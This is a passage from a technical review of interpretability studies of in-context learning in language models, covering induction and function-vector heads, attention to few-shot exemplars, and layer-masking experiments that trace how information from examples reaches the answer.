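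These appear to be per-token averages, which are a poor measure of the weight on a whole passage. Judging by the prompt lengths, a passage had about 530 tokens, while the question and answer together had about 22. A passage with a tenth of their weight per token would still get more than twice their total. So the weights alone do not justify the claim that the model hardly uses the passages. The replacement test supports that claim much better, at least for two models from 2023.

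### Exemplar tokens that mislead

Weight on an exemplar can also cause mistakes. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about 6 jars of sprinkles, each enough for 8 cupcakes. When the only exemplar in the prompt was about jars that hold 160 quarters each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began its solution with 6 × 160 = 960. With an exemplar about buying a bicycle instead, it solved the problem.

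Yan and colleagues traced such errors with saliency scores, which multiply each attention weight by how strongly the model's loss responds to a change in that weight. The "160" strongly influenced the output but had taken in little information from the words around it. They argue that such a token still represents mainly itself, and that the model can use it out of context.

The method treats a token as isolated in a layer if its attention to itself, averaged over all heads, exceeds 1/n, where n is the token's position within its exemplar. This threshold is roughly the weight the token would give itself if it spread its attention evenly. For the 40th token of an exemplar, the threshold is 2.5%, so a token there that puts 10% of its weight on itself counts as isolated. The method then sets the weight from the output position to that token to zero in every head of the layer. It exempts the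 first token of the prompt because that token serves as a sink.

With one GSM8K exemplar, the method blocked about 25 of 161 tokens in Llama-3-8B, most often equals signs and the brackets that mark calculations in that dataset. The following results are for four exemplars:

| Task | Llama-3-8B | With blocking | Llama-3-70B | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 40.9% | 46.9% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
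| GSM8K | 70.3% | 71.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Last letters of words | 58.7% | 62.0% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The largest gain, on AQuA, was 15 of 254 problems, and the larger model gained only one problem there. On GSM8K with one to six exemplars, three models each gained an average of 1.5 to 1.8 points. The average gain was larger when the exemplars resembled the test question (1.9 points) than when they were random (1.4 points), as one would expect if the model mixes up similar problems.

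The choice of exemplar can change many individual answers even when overall accuracy changes little. Yan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on GSM8K with each of 45 exemplars on its own. Accuracy varied by only 4 points, but just 198 of the 1,319 problems had the same outcome with all 45.

They then collected problems that the model nearly always solved, each paired with an exemplar that had made the model fail. Blocking the isolated tokens fixed many of these failures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any change to the prompt or computation might lead the model to solve a problem it usually gets right. Blocking an equal number of random exemplar tokens would have been a useful control.

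Yan and colleagues compared their method with blocking all attention weight from the output position to the exemplars. Blocking also prevented many of the errors, but accuracy fell substantially on the 146 problems that the model had solved with all 45 exemplars, and the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer much less often. If the block included the prompt's first token, the loss of that attention sink may explain part of these declines. If it didn't, Llama-3-8B was still relying on direct attention to the exemplars while it wrote, even though the test question's tokens had already been able to attend to them.

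## Which heads read the examples, and what do they take from them?

In their blocking test, Yan and colleagues simultaneously blocked all heads at the output position from attending to the exemplars. Other researchers have looked for the specific heads that carry information from the exemplars to the answer. Most of this work concerns induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task.

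### Induction heads

The answer to the egg problem ends with "The answer is 9." Suppose the model has just written "The". In both exemplars, the word after "The" is "answer". An induction head lets the model reuse that pattern, with help from a second head in a lower layer:

1. As the model processes the exemplars, the lower head attends from each token to the one before it. At the exemplar token "answer", it adds the information that the previous token was "The".
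2. At the "The" that the model has just written, the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by The". Most of its weight goes to the two exemplar tokens "answer".
3. The head copies the value vectors of those tokens, which makes "answer" more likely as the next word.

Because the process takes two heads in different layers, models with a single layer do not have induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues note.

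Two words later, the same mechanism would mislead the model. The exemplars follow "The answer is" with "7" and "5", so a head that only copied would favor those numbers. Literal copying from the exemplars can therefore supply the format of the last line, but the 9 has to come from the model's own working.

To measure how strongly a head behaves like this, researchers use a sequence of random tokens repeated once, so that only the repetition can guide the head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses N = 1,000 common tokens. Its induction score is the average weight that a head in the second copy puts on the token that should come next:

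$$\text{induction score}=\frac{a_{N+1,\,2}+a_{N+2,\,3}+\dots+a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

The second half of the sequence repeats the first N tokens, so the token at position N + 1 is the same as the one at position 1, and position 2 holds the token that followed it the first time. Later tokens in the copy match in the same way. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6, and an induction head there should attend to the first B, at position 2. If a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 on the right tokens at positions 6 to 9, its score is the average, 0.8. With N = 1,000, a head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.0007.

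The score measures only where the head attends, but Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires that the head's output make the attended token more likely.

### Function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, scored heads by their effect instead. Their prompts are lists of word pairs, such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", where the right answer is "dry". They first ran many antonym prompts with different words and averaged each head's output at the last token. The average keeps what the prompts share, mainly the task.

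They then shuffled the outputs among the exemplars ("hot: small, big: cold, wet:"), which makes "dry" less likely. Finally, they ran the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its antonym average, and measured how far the right answer y recovered:

$$\text{score}=P(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt, head's output replaced})-P(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the replacement raises the probability of "dry" from 0.20 to 0.26, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. A head's function-vector score is the average of these scores over many prompts and tasks.

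GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the highest scores and added up their average outputs to get a single vector for each task, the function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of new prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, for test words that the model got right with ten proper exemplars:

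| Model | Shuffled exemplars | Shuffled, with vector | No exemplars | No exemplars, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

A prompt without examples contained only the test word, so nothing in it indicated the task. The vector supplied most of the missing information about the task, even though it came from prompts with other words.

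The function-vector score comes from an intervention, so it does not depend on where a head attends. The ten heads identified in GPT-J put most of their attention weight on the exemplars' outputs, such as "cold" and "small", so these heads attend most to the tokens they use.

### Which kind matters for few-shot answers?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt. They removed the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks.

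The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and the overlap was 5% to 15% in the rest. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. An experiment that removes induction heads can therefore also remove function-vector heads, which carry information about the task.

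Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap grew with model size.

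This result revises Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Copying helps to predict ordinary documents because names and phrases recur in them, but it cannot produce a new antonym that doesn't appear in the examples.

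Model size also matters. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence came from small models, and they described their evidence for large models as correlational.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. Sparing the top function-vector heads also removes from the induction group the heads already known to affect few-shot answers. Still, the experiment shows that an induction pattern alone doesn't make a head important for few-shot tasks.

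The two kinds of head may be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had high function-vector scores early on. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simple first version of the function-vector mechanism.

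A newer replication, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), found a similar ranking. The team trained three models of about 3 billion parameters: an ordinary one, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But when the team removed larger fractions of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends partly on how the model was built.

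### Induction patterns that a model hardly needs

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding snippets to the training data, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They compared the resulting models with models trained only on natural text. In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier. Few-shot performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

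They then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, or as many random heads. These are the relative changes in the average few-shot score on simple tasks such as capitalizing a word:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
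| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the models trained with snippets depended less on their induction heads. A pattern can therefore be easy to see in the attention weights without being "load-bearing", Sabry and Belz's term for a pattern the model needs for the task. The numbers are noisy, though, since removing random heads produced a gain of 17%.

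Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, even at 1 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz did not exclude induction heads that also had high function-vector scores.

### How the exemplars add up

Todd and colleagues' function vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't show what each exemplar contributes. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at the prompt's last token. They mainly used Google's Gemma 2 2B and short tasks such as naming a country's capital.

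To isolate exemplar i, they masked the prompt so that the last token could attend only to that exemplar and the test question. This gave a vector v_i for each exemplar. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i$$

Each exemplar's weight depends only on its place in the prompt, and the same weights had to fit a whole batch of prompts. The fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction) and a mean R² of at least 0.875. Wang and colleagues then added the rebuilt vectors to prompts without exemplars and recovered most of the accuracy that the original vectors gave.

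Some of this follows from how attention works. With everything else fixed, a head's output is always a weighted average of what it would output for each region alone, as in the earlier split between exemplars and question. It is less obvious that one set of weights should work for different prompts and for several heads together.

On ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads mostly gave more weight to later exemplars. To test whether content could override position, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which about two thirds of the exemplars were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, for example, "put: put" could also be an example of repeating the word, while "go: went" rules that out. On these prompts, the heads gave more weight to the unambiguous exemplars.

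The preference for unambiguous exemplars was much stronger when the exemplars could attend to one another. In one past-tense test, three of the ten exemplars were unambiguous, so an even split would have given those three 30% of the attention weight on exemplars. They received 32% when the exemplars could not attend to one another and 61% when they could.

Wang and colleagues traced the preference to the keys. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous exemplars with keys from unambiguous ones in other prompts, the preference disappeared and position again accounted for most of the split.

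### Where the heads attend and what they copy

Letting exemplars attend to one another changes their keys, which affect where later heads attend, and their value vectors, which determine what those heads copy. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran the model with and without attention between exemplars and combined the recorded activations in all four ways. For each combination, they measured how well the resulting function vector worked in prompts without exemplars. The accuracies below are invented:

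| | Values from isolated exemplars | Values from connected exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys from the isolated run | 40% | 45% |
| Queries and keys from the connected run | 60% | 70% |

Switching the queries and keys adds 20 points in the first column and 25 in the second, or 22.5 on average. Switching the values adds 5 points in the first row and 10 in the second, or 7.5 on average. The two averages add up to the total gain of 30 points.

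In the experiments, the queries and keys usually contributed more and helped more consistently than the new value vectors, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. So the vector improved mainly because the heads put more attention weight on better exemplars.

Another test replaced only the query vector at the last token. In most of the ambiguous tasks, a query from a run with a different test question lowered the total attention weight on the exemplars. A query from a run with exemplars of an unrelated task instead moved weight from the unambiguous exemplars to the ambiguous ones. So the total weight on the exemplars and the way it is divided among them can have different causes.

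This is the best evidence so far that attention weights indicate which exemplars a model uses. The heads matter for the answer, they attend most to the exemplars that reveal the task, and changing where they attend changes the quality of the task vector. But the tasks have one-word answers, and accuracy was measured by adding the vectors to other prompts. Even in these heads, the extra weight on the last exemplar of an ordinary prompt mostly reflects its position, so it does not show that this exemplar is the most useful.

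### Recognizing a task and learning it

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways exemplars can help, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model works out what the task is from the inputs and labels, then relies on what it learned in training, so it does not matter which label the exemplars give each input. In task learning, the model learns from the exemplars how inputs map to labels.

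When the labels in the examples are random, a model can recognize the task but can't learn from them which label goes with which input. For instance, film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" at random still show that the task is to judge sentiment. Arbitrary but consistent labels, such as 0 for one class and 1 for the other, require the model to learn what each label means from the examples. Pan and colleagues tested both kinds of labels on 16 classification datasets with three families of models. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for small models but hardly rose with model size or the number of examples, whereas accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both.

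For the egg prompt, recognition would mean identifying the task as school arithmetic with written working. A model that can already do arithmetic gains little from the pairing of questions with answers.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads responsible for task recognition and those responsible for task learning. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more likely as the residual stream points further along its vector. They scored each head for recognition by how much of its output lies in the space spanned by the labels' vectors, and for learning by how far that part of the output points towards the right label and away from the wrong ones.

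Suppose "positive" has the output vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive":

| Head's output | Part in the label space | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 0) | √10 = 3.16 | (3 − 1) / 3.16 = 0.63 |
| (3, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 0) | √18 = 4.24 | (3 − 3) / 4.24 = 0 |

The second head makes both labels more likely but does nothing to choose between them.

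Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads of each kind from Llama-3-8B and tested it on seven datasets with eight exemplars. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were among the task's labels, correct or not, from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads cut that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

Recognition heads attend more to the exemplars' labels than other heads do, while learning heads put much of their attention on the test question. So a head can help produce the right label even if it puts little attention on the exemplars.

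Such a head might detect the sentiment of the question and favor the matching word, without using the exemplars' pairing. One result from Yang and colleagues counts against this as a full explanation: when they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy by about as much as before. If the heads apply a pairing that only the exemplars show, information about it must reach them, possibly through the question's own tokens.

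Induction heads resembled recognition heads in their rankings and in the damage that removing them caused. This fits the egg example, where copying reproduces the form of an answer but can't determine its content.

### Heads that work against the right answer

Attention to the exemplars can also make a right answer less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) tested three Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with four exemplars, each a pair of numbers labeled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the sum exceeds 7. Some heads that were sensitive to the exemplars' labels supported the right label, while others suppressed it.

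The supporting heads put 34% to 52% of their attention weight on the exemplars' labels, and the suppressing heads put 9 to 17 percentage points less there. Setting the suppressing heads' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's lead in log probability by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both left the lead unchanged, so testing the two groups only together would have suggested that these heads have no effect.

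However, the models did poorly on this task, choosing between two labels with only 55% to 61% accuracy. The heads' roles also depend on the task. One group of heads suppressed right answers in the number task but supported them in the antonym task.

### How many heads share the work?

Ten heads were enough to build GPT-J's function vectors, but in newer models the work may be spread across more heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the computation in Qwen3-4B and two other models of similar size. Its main prompts label up to 12 sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabeled sentence.

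About 20 heads in the middle layers move the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. Then about 90 heads in the upper layers, acting at the end of the prompt, attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these as induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Olsson and colleagues had suggested such "fuzzy" matching, which a score based on random tokens could easily miss.

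No single head directly raised the right label's lead by more than 0.2 nats, so a typical lead of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Removing six of the heads that store the classes did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. An experiment that removes one head at a time might therefore find no important heads, even though the group is essential.

If no label has appeared twice, these heads put their attention weight on the sink at the start of the prompt instead of the exemplars, and favor neither label. When there are more exemplars of the matching class, the total weight on them stays roughly the same, so each gets less. A fall in the weight per exemplar would therefore not show how much the group matters.

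In Qwen3-4B, 90 of the 1,152 heads, or about 8%, read the labels. Most heads belong to other groups or have no known part in the task, so an average over all heads could hide the ones that read the examples, as an average over one layer can. If 2% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B read the examples, that would be about 16 of its 784 heads.

Cheng and colleagues chose the last layer, which makes it even less likely that they included a head that reads the examples, if Qwen2.5-7B resembles the other models. Todd and colleagues found their strongest heads in the early-middle layers of GPT-J, and the heads that read labels in Qwen3-4B are mainly in layers 21 to 29 of 36.

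A map would be more informative if researchers first selected heads for their effect on the answer. For GSM8K, they would need to adapt the function-vector score to multi-token solutions, because it relies on the probability of a single short answer.

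## Can examples shape an answer that gives them little weight?

Yes, because information from an exemplar can first move to another token, such as a word in the test question. The position that produces the answer can then get that information from that token without attending to the exemplar.

### A two-layer example

A model with two layers and one attention head per layer might receive a prompt of five tokens: "dog", "=", "chien", "cat" and "=". The example translates "dog" into French, so the next word should be "chat". If the example were "dog = Hund", it should be the German "Katze".

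We need to follow three numbers at each position. The first stands for French, the second for German and the third for the meaning "cat". The token "cat" starts with (0, 0, 1).

1. In layer 1, the head at "cat" puts 0.8 of its weight on "chien", whose value vector is (1, 0, 0). All other tokens have value vectors of zero in this layer. The head therefore adds (0.8, 0, 0), and the vector at "cat" becomes (0.8, 0, 1). At the last "=", the head attends only to that token itself and adds nothing.
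2. In layer 2, the head at the last "=" puts practically all of its weight on "cat" and copies the vector it finds there.
3. The model gives "chat" a score of five times the sum of the first and third numbers, which is 9. It gives "Katze" five times the sum of the second and third, which is 5. If no other word competes, the softmax gives "chat" a probability of 98%.

| Prompt | Weight on the exemplar at the last "=" | "chat" | "Katze" |
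|---|---|---|---|
| "dog = chien" | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| "dog = Hund" | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| "dog = chien", exemplar masked in layer 2 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| "dog = chien", exemplar masked in both layers | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The last "=" does not attend to the exemplar in either layer, yet changing one word of the exemplar reverses the answer. Masking the exemplar in layer 2 does not change the answer, because there was no weight to remove. The exemplar's influence appears only in the 0.8 in layer 1's row for "cat", which a measurement covering only the answer's rows would miss.

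A real model has far too many of these routes to inspect one by one. Qwen2.5-7B has 296,352 pairs of attention heads in which the second head is in a higher layer than the first, and each pair could use any token between the exemplar and the answer as the relay.

### Masking the exemplars from one layer upward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) looked for the layer above which a model no longer needs to attend to its examples. Each prompt had five sentences translated between English and French, followed by a sentence to translate. The labels were a neutral "Q:" and "A:", so the task was clear only from the examples and, in some runs, an instruction.

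They then masked this context from a chosen layer upward. If the mask starts at layer 20, layers 1 to 19 work normally, but from layer 20 upward no position can attend to the exemplars. They repeated the test for every starting layer and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

When the mask started in a low layer, the models scored close to zero. As the starting layer moved up through the middle of the model, the score jumped by more than 20 points within a few layers, then leveled off near the normal score.

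| Model | Layers | Starting layer at which the score levels off |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 13–15 |
| BLOOM-3B | 30 | 15–20 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about 25 |

These layers are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Sia and colleagues place the point in LLaMA-7B at about layer 14 for translation into English and about layer 18 for translation into French. The number of exemplars hardly affected this point in GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

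Masking the source sentence as well, so that the model could attend only to its own output, lowered scores far more. LLaMA-7B and GPT-Neo never came close to their normal scores, even when the mask started in a high layer. So the upper layers still need the source sentence, but no longer need the exemplars.

LLaMA-7B can therefore translate with exactly zero weight on the exemplars in roughly the upper half of its layers, but it fails if it can't attend to them in the lower half. For such a model, a last-layer map like Cheng and colleagues' could be completely blue in the exemplar columns even though the answer depends on the exemplars.

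*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, the expanded version of the study, reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the score also levels off when Sia and colleagues mask the test sentence, though only a few layers before the end. The model can therefore translate a sentence without attending to it in the last few layers. Since the translation still depends on that sentence, low weight in the last layer doesn't show that a model ignored a text.

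However, layer-from masking doesn't show how the information travels. Sia and colleagues conclude that the task is by then encoded in the test sentence's own vectors, as in the toy model. But in the layers below the mask, the position that produces the answer can also attend directly to the exemplars, so it may have got the task information from them there. The last layer's attention map would look the same in both cases.

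The first version tested only translation, on models from 2023 or earlier. The expanded version adds Llama 3.1, from 2024, and code generation. StarCoder2, a model specialized in code, showed the same sharp rise, at layer 19 in the 3-billion-parameter version and layers 20 to 23 in the 7-billion one. Llama 2 was poor at writing code, and its score rose only gradually as the mask moved up. The sharp rise may therefore be limited to tasks that a model already does well.

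### Label words as collection points

In the toy model, the relay was a word in the question, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found relays inside the exemplars in *Label Words are Anchors*. They gave GPT2-XL and GPT-J four text-classification tasks, with one exemplar per class, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive". They proposed that in the lower layers, label words like "Positive" collect information from the text before them, and that in the upper layers, the final position reads this information from the label words.

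To test the first part, they stopped the label words from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' output considerably, but doing it in the last five hardly changed it. Isolating other words, chosen at random, also had little effect. To test the second part, they compared the attention weight from the final position to each label word with the model's answer. In the upper layers, this weight predicted the answer with an AUC of almost 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

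They then removed the text of the exemplars altogether. They ran the exemplars through the model once, stored the vectors at a few tokens in every layer, and let the test question attend only to those. These are the average accuracies:

| What remains of the exemplars | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Stored vectors of label and formatting words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Stored vectors of formatting words and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
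| The same, best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Label and formatting words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

GPT-J lost about one point with the stored vectors and 16 with the same words as plain text. The vectors must therefore have held information from the reviews that the words lack. Vectors from other words can hold such information too, since the best random choice came within about three points of the label words. Wang, Li and colleagues tested only classification, on models with at most 6 billion parameters.

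In such models, weight on a label can bring in information about the whole exemplar.

Small networks can learn to read labels in this way from scratch. Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, trained tiny transformers on sequences of inputs and labels. In a one-layer network, the final position attended mainly to the exemplars' inputs. A two-layer network with eight heads started out the same way, but then its accuracy jumped and the final position attended mainly to the labels. Attending to the labels would bring in much less information in a one-layer network, because a label's vector there can't contain anything from the input before it.

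### Is it the label or the colon before it?

The stored vectors in GPT-J included those of formatting words such as "Sentiment:", and label vectors alone were not enough. Wang, Li and colleagues thought that the formatting showed the model what kind of answer to give. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They compared the vectors at different tokens in Llama 3 70B with those of a separate model built to represent the meaning of sentences. The vectors at the colon just before the label matched best, and those at the label itself matched poorly.

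Researchers have proposed that the model summarizes each exemplar's text at the colon, copies that summary to the label, and then attends from the colon at the end of the prompt to the labels of similar exemplars. They tested each step in Llama 3 8B by cutting the connection it relies on in every layer. The intact model scored 68.6% with four exemplars.

| Connection cut | Change in accuracy (points) |
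|---|---|
| Exemplar text to the colon after it | −30.6 |
| Question text to the final colon | −28.4 |
| Colon to the label after it | −3.4 |
| Labels to the final colon | −10.2 |
| For comparison: no exemplars in the prompt | −17.9 |

Cutting the same number of random connections lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, so all of the connections in Cho and colleagues' three-step route matter. But the table suggests that much of the information travels outside this route, which they call dominant. When the final colon couldn't attend to any label, the model still scored almost 8 points higher than with no exemplars. The step from colon to label adds only 3.4 points. Cho and colleagues suggest some bypasses, including one in which later colons take information directly from earlier ones.

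The first row also shows a weakness of cutting connections. Stopping the exemplars' text from reaching the colon did more harm than leaving the exemplars out, so some of the damage must come from disrupting the model, not just from losing information.

### Routes between positions in Gemma 2

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used a gentler method on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024. Each prompt lists pairs, such as countries and their capitals, followed by one input without its output. The researchers treat every pair of positions as an edge along which information can flow.

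To block the edge from "France" to "Paris", they run a second prompt that replaces all inputs and outputs with random words but keeps the separators between them. Whenever "Paris" attends to "France" in the original prompt, it gets the keys and values from the second prompt, in every layer and head. Other positions still get the original ones. This keeps the prompt's format intact and removes only the information about its content.

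They first kept just three kinds of edges: from each exemplar's input to its own output, from each exemplar's output to the final separator, and from the test input to the final separator. In this parallel circuit, exemplars can't get information from one another, and the test input can't get any from the exemplars. They then added links from each exemplar to the next (for capitalization, from each output to all later outputs). These are the results with ten exemplars:

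| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With added links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalize a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The parallel circuit recovers at least 85% of the full accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the other two, where adding the links makes up most of the difference. The links are still needed in larger models on capitalization, where the parallel circuit reached only 16% in the 9-billion-parameter version and 34% in the 27-billion one. On capitals, the parallel circuit did much better in both larger models than in the small one.

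Bakalova and colleagues call the two stages contextualizing and aggregating. In the lower layers, exemplars take in information from earlier ones. In the middle and upper layers, the final separator collects the results, largely through function-vector heads. The colon-like separators inside the exemplars contributed little on these tasks, in contrast to what Cho and colleagues found. But the two studies used different templates, and cutting a connection to a separator may remove information about both format and content.

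### What travels along these routes

The same method can show what kind of information an edge carries. Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final separator receives from the exemplars' outputs with activations from other prompts. Accuracy stayed high when those prompts had different but correct pairs from the same task, but it collapsed in four of the five tasks when the pairs were wrong, such as "France, London" and "Canada, Beijing". So these edges carry information about the task, and the particular choice of correct pairs makes no difference to the answer.

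Matching people with sports was the exception. Wrong pairs preserved more than 90% of the accuracy, so the exemplars only had to show that inputs are people and outputs are sports.

One of the added links is a real example of the route in the toy model, running from the last exemplar's input to the test input and then to the final separator. On the capitals task, this route provided part of the benefit of the links between inputs. Those links carried the information that the inputs are countries, much as "cat" carried the information that the target language was French. Weight on the test question in this model is therefore partly weight on information from an exemplar.

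The exemplars still received direct attention, though, and the tasks failed when the final separator could not get usable information from their outputs. Gemma 2 therefore does not rely only on the indirect route in these tasks. Since the method blocks an edge in all layers at once, it can't show whether the last layer takes part.

How a head divides its weight among the exemplars had little effect on accuracy. Swapping in keys or queries from other prompts for the same task barely changed it, for example from 80% to 81% on capitals. Evidently, accuracy did not depend on the heads picking out the exemplars most similar to the question.

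### When exemplars disagree

Links between exemplars became more important when some of the past-tense exemplars were ambiguous, like "put, put". When seven of the ten exemplars were ambiguous, the full model still scored 95%, but the parallel circuit fell from its usual 93% to 56%. Adding links between neighboring exemplars raised the circuit's score to 68%, and adding a larger set of links, some of them through the separators, raised it to 90%.

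To see which exemplars benefit, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final separator reads from only the ambiguous or only the clear exemplars. The replacements came from prompts in which all exemplars were of one kind:

| Exemplars replaced | From an all-ambiguous prompt | From an all-clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous ones | 90% | 94% |
| The three clear ones | 2% | 46% |

Without any replacement, this circuit scores 90%. It falls to 46% even though the replacements are good examples of the past tense, because they have had no contact with ambiguous exemplars. A clear exemplar apparently changes when ambiguous ones surround it, in a way that lets it outweigh them.

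The links may have changed the keys so that clear examples received more weight, as in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. The replacements here included the keys, so they would have removed that advantage. Such a change in the keys would also explain why swapping them made no difference on the ordinary tasks, where all examples were equally clear.

### How much must exemplars attend to one another?

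Links between exemplars can be quite short-range, at least when there are many exemplars. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, divided long lists of exemplars into blocks. Each block could attend to itself, to nearby earlier blocks and to the first block of the prompt, which served as an attention sink. Only the test question could attend to the whole prompt.

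On Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' questions with 77 possible labels, a version of Llama 2 7B with a 32,000-token limit reached 95% of its normal performance with blocks of 50 examples. Results were similar on the other datasets. With fewer than ten examples per block, accuracy was close to zero.

With a block size of 50, an exemplar can still attend to as many as 199 others, counting those in the neighboring blocks and the sink, and information can travel further from block to block through successive layers. Even so, the pattern removes almost all long-range attention between exemplars, with little loss in performance.

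Bertsch and colleagues also kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. With blocks of about ten or more exemplars, this raised accuracy greatly, even though each exemplar could attend to no more exemplars than before. They conclude that having many exemplars helps mainly because the test question can retrieve from more of them. With smaller blocks, adding more blocks lowered accuracy.

Exemplars also need neighbors with varied labels. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 exemplars by label on another dataset, Clinic-150, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. In a sorted list, most exemplars have only neighbors with the same label, so their representations can't include much information about how the labels differ.

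Very small blocks failed completely, which is odd because Gemma 2 could learn the past tense from exemplars with no links between them. Banking-77 is a harder task, with 77 labels to tell apart. The methods also differ. Bertsch and colleagues masked attention, which produces vectors that never occurred in training, while Bakalova and colleagues supplied activations from ordinary runs.

### Which tasks allow low weight?

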